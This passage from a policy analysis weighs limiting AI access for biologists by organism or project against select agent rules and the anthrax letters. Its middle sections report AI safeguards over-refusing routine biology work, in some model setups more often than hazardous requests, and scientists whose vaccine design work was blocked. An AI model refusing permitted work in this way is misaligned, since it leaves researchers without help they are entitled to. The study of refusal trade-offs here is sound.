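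If the Justice Department was right, a limit by agent would have changed nothing. Ivins's authorized work involved the anthrax bacterium, so any scope statement for him would have listed it. A limit by project might have helped a little. Growing and purifying spores could have fallen within his approved work, but a request for help preparing them in a form the work didn't need might have stood out. That would have mattered only if he had asked an AI model for help, and someone with his experience might not have needed it. The National Research Council found no scientific basis for estimating what skills the attacker needed or how long the preparation took, which could have been days or months.

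If the Justice Department was wrong, the case is weaker evidence about insiders. Limiting AI access to registered agents could have made it much harder for an attacker who wasn't authorized to work with anthrax to get help from AI.

In the case of the anthrax letters, records might have been more useful than limits on access. When the FBI asked CDC which laboratories held the strain, the list was probably incomplete, according to Morse, because only laboratories that shipped or received agents had to register at the time. An AI developer's logs could have given investigators leads regardless of which agents each account covered. The Tier 1 suitability checks, a later federal response to insider threats, also focus on people rather than organisms. For this threat, the evidence favors vetting and monitoring researchers over narrowing the list of organisms.

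### What controls cost select agent research

The most-cited estimate of what biosecurity rules cost is from Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (*PNAS*, 2010). They compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus from before and after the two laws, which tightened the select agent rules, with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover. They also interviewed researchers by phone. Morse gives their figures for papers per million dollars of research funding, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

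| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | About 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | About 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | About 1.5 times |

Funding per paper also rose for *Klebsiella*, which was unregulated, so the laws can't explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. If *Klebsiella* reflects the general trend, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

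Even those smaller numbers may overstate the effect. Morse points out that the analysis did not account for the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal studies in high containment. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse worked at CDC and co-chaired the committee that developed the original rules, so he is not neutral, but these objections are sound. Funding for the field also grew quickly after 2001, and new money can take years to produce papers.

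The same study found that total output rose, more institutions took part and new scientists entered the field, although many did not stay. Journalists could therefore describe it in opposite ways. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reported that the laws did not stifle research but made it more costly, while The Scientist headlined its article *Biosecurity laws hobble research*.

None of these multiples can be applied to AI access, because the select agent rules require secure buildings, inventories and federal background checks, which a scope statement would not. The delays and paperwork under those rules are a closer comparison. Researchers interviewed by Dias and colleagues said collaboration had become slower and more tedious. Berger and colleagues heard from laboratories that had cut staff and visiting scientist programs to save on personnel security, and from scientists who had moved to unregulated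 topics while they waited for reviews. They spoke to a limited number of people and did not try to estimate how common these effects were.

Scientists may support controls even when those controls burden them. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had paid for security upgrades out of research funds. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that select agents should be regulated, and they rated the individual security check as the most effective part of the rules. That rating supports vetting people more than it supports limiting what each of them may study.

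### What AI safeguards cost biologists

No published survey appears to show how many biologists have been blocked by AI safeguards or how much work they have lost as a result. The Microbiology Society's *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026) found that 79% of respondents use AI in their research, but only 63 people responded. Tests of the models provide better evidence.

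Wintermute and colleagues gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a biological hazard, usually in an attached file. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. One routine task was to design molecules that bind a cobra toxin, much as an antivenom does. One hazardous task was to help produce a toxic protein, but the request didn't mention that it was toxic. Refusal rates on the two sets were so closely correlated that the researchers suspect both depended on the wording of the request.

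Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had processed the task. The filter blocked 40% of routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4%. Not all the routine tasks were harmless, so some of those refusals may have been reasonable. Many of the authors work at companies that use AI for biology and would gain from fewer refusals. The authors did not test Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models.

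*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how the target organism affects whether AI models refuse protein design requests. It used 47 sets of three requests. The task stayed the same within each set, but the target changed from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a select agent or another organism that requires maximum containment. Refusal rates for the 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the three kinds of target apart, although it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. A developer could therefore make its safeguards stricter without making them better at telling dangerous targets from ordinary ones. Weidener and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such filters prevent meaningful misuse or mainly impede research.

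Some users say safeguards get in the way of legitimate biology work. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist describes answering the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines and running into safeguards when trying to use ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for a computational design. On OpenAI's user forum, the writer of *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* complains of a trusted access warning during what the writer calls ordinary biomedical work. Patrick Boyle, who co-wrote *BioSecBench-Refusal*, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his "daily experience is one of frustration". These are self-reports from people who were annoyed enough to write, so they can't show how common the problem is.

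All of this evidence concerns default safeguards, which any access program would relax for its members. It supports admitting more scientists quickly. It counts against limiting members to registered agents and approved projects only to the extent that scope checks make the same mistakes as the default safeguards, or that paperwork keeps scientists out.

### Objections and replies

Users can adapt methods for an approved organism to one outside the approved scope. But this takes skill, and a novice or someone who steals an account has less of it than the account's owner. Limiting access to registered agents therefore most hinders the people who depend most on AI, at least when the help is specific to an organism.

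Approvals are also a poor guide to the danger of information, because biosafety committees mainly assess containment. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how the first federal laws after the 2001 attacks similarly tightened control over dangerous agents and the people who could hold them, not over knowledge. A developer could use an approval only to confirm that a project exists and that an institution is responsible for it, then judge separately what its model would add. The scientist would then face two reviews, which is hard to justify for low-risk work.

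The objection about serendipity is harder to answer. A scientist comparing how several pathogens enter cells may not know which of them matters until she has looked at all of them, so she can't name it in her application. The researchers whose work on snake venom led to a blood pressure drug might have struggled to describe that project at the start. A developer could let vetted users compare published data on any organism, and allow a few exploratory requests each month that are logged but don't require an amendment to the approved project. Neither would help someone whose idea depends on the capabilities that stay blocked. Some research would still be lost, and no one could measure how much, because there is no record of the experiments that scientists never thought of.

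Small and foreign laboratories often lack the right paperwork. The Lassa researcher, for example, needs no select agent registration to design a vaccine on a computer, and a laboratory in Nigeria would have no US approval to show. A developer could accept a sponsor or a local license instead. Broad access has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its vetting also favors established institutions. But each additional document a developer requires will exclude more of these laboratories, and Berger and colleagues report that compliance costs had already led some US institutions to give up select agent research.

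Scientists may also hesitate to describe every project to an AI company, especially one that does biology itself, as Anthropic does, according to Business Standard. But a scope statement would reveal less than the questions scientists then ask the model, and broad access depends on storing those questions for review. Confidentiality is a problem whenever scientists use the model on unpublished work. Contracts and customer-controlled storage would help whether access is broad or restricted.

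Finally, a valid registration may create false confidence. Morse reports a similar worry about the select agent rules, since someone with microbiological training can isolate many of the listed agents from nature. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis, also criticizes the rules for covering whole genomes but leaving out other genetic sequences of concern. A developer can guard against false confidence by using a registration only to decide what an account may unlock, never to reduce monitoring. But reviewers with too many false flags will be tempted to dismiss those from registered laboratories first.

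### Narrow scope for the highest-risk work only

The 2005 select agent rules treated all listed agents alike, and critics complained that this made research on the less dangerous ones needlessly difficult. In 2009, a federal advisory board recommended that the government shorten the list or divide it by risk. After a presidential order in 2010, a federal panel chose 13 agents for Tier 1, the highest-risk category. Some scientists want controls on data to be similarly selective. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would control certain biological data much as hospitals control health records.

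A hypothetical program shows why selectivity could work for AI access. It has 400 laboratories with five users each, and only 20 of the laboratories need help altering a pathogen. If the developer unlocked that help for everyone, 2,000 people could get it for any agent. Granting it by project would take 20 detailed scope statements and limit it to 100 people, each for one agent. Writing another 380 statements for the remaining laboratories would not reduce the number of people with access, because those laboratories would not have that capability anyway.

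Suppose working under a detailed project scope takes each user an extra hour a month, worth $100. A full scheme covering all 2,000 users would cost $2.4 million a year, and a limited one covering 100 would cost $120,000. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, the full scheme would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of an attack by about 1 in 4,200, and the limited scheme if it lowered it by about 1 in 83,000. The available evidence can't show whether either scheme has an effect that small. The calculation also leaves out delayed discoveries, and a delay to one vaccine could cost more than all the lost hours. On these numbers, people who fear a catastrophe will accept the full scheme, but people who expect AI to speed up cures will reject it. Both groups can more easily accept the limited scheme because it interrupts so few scientists.

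Like least privilege in general, the limited scheme protects least when the approved work is itself dangerous. Those 100 people would therefore need the closest personal vetting and the longest record-keeping. Laboratories would also have a reason to describe risky work as routine to avoid the stricter process.

The developer can reduce that temptation by deciding when the stricter process applies based on the capability a scientist requests, rather than on how the laboratory describes itself or which organism it works with. The diagnostic laboratory could then work under a broad, monitored grant, even though its bacterium is a select agent. It would need a project grant only for help altering the bacterium.
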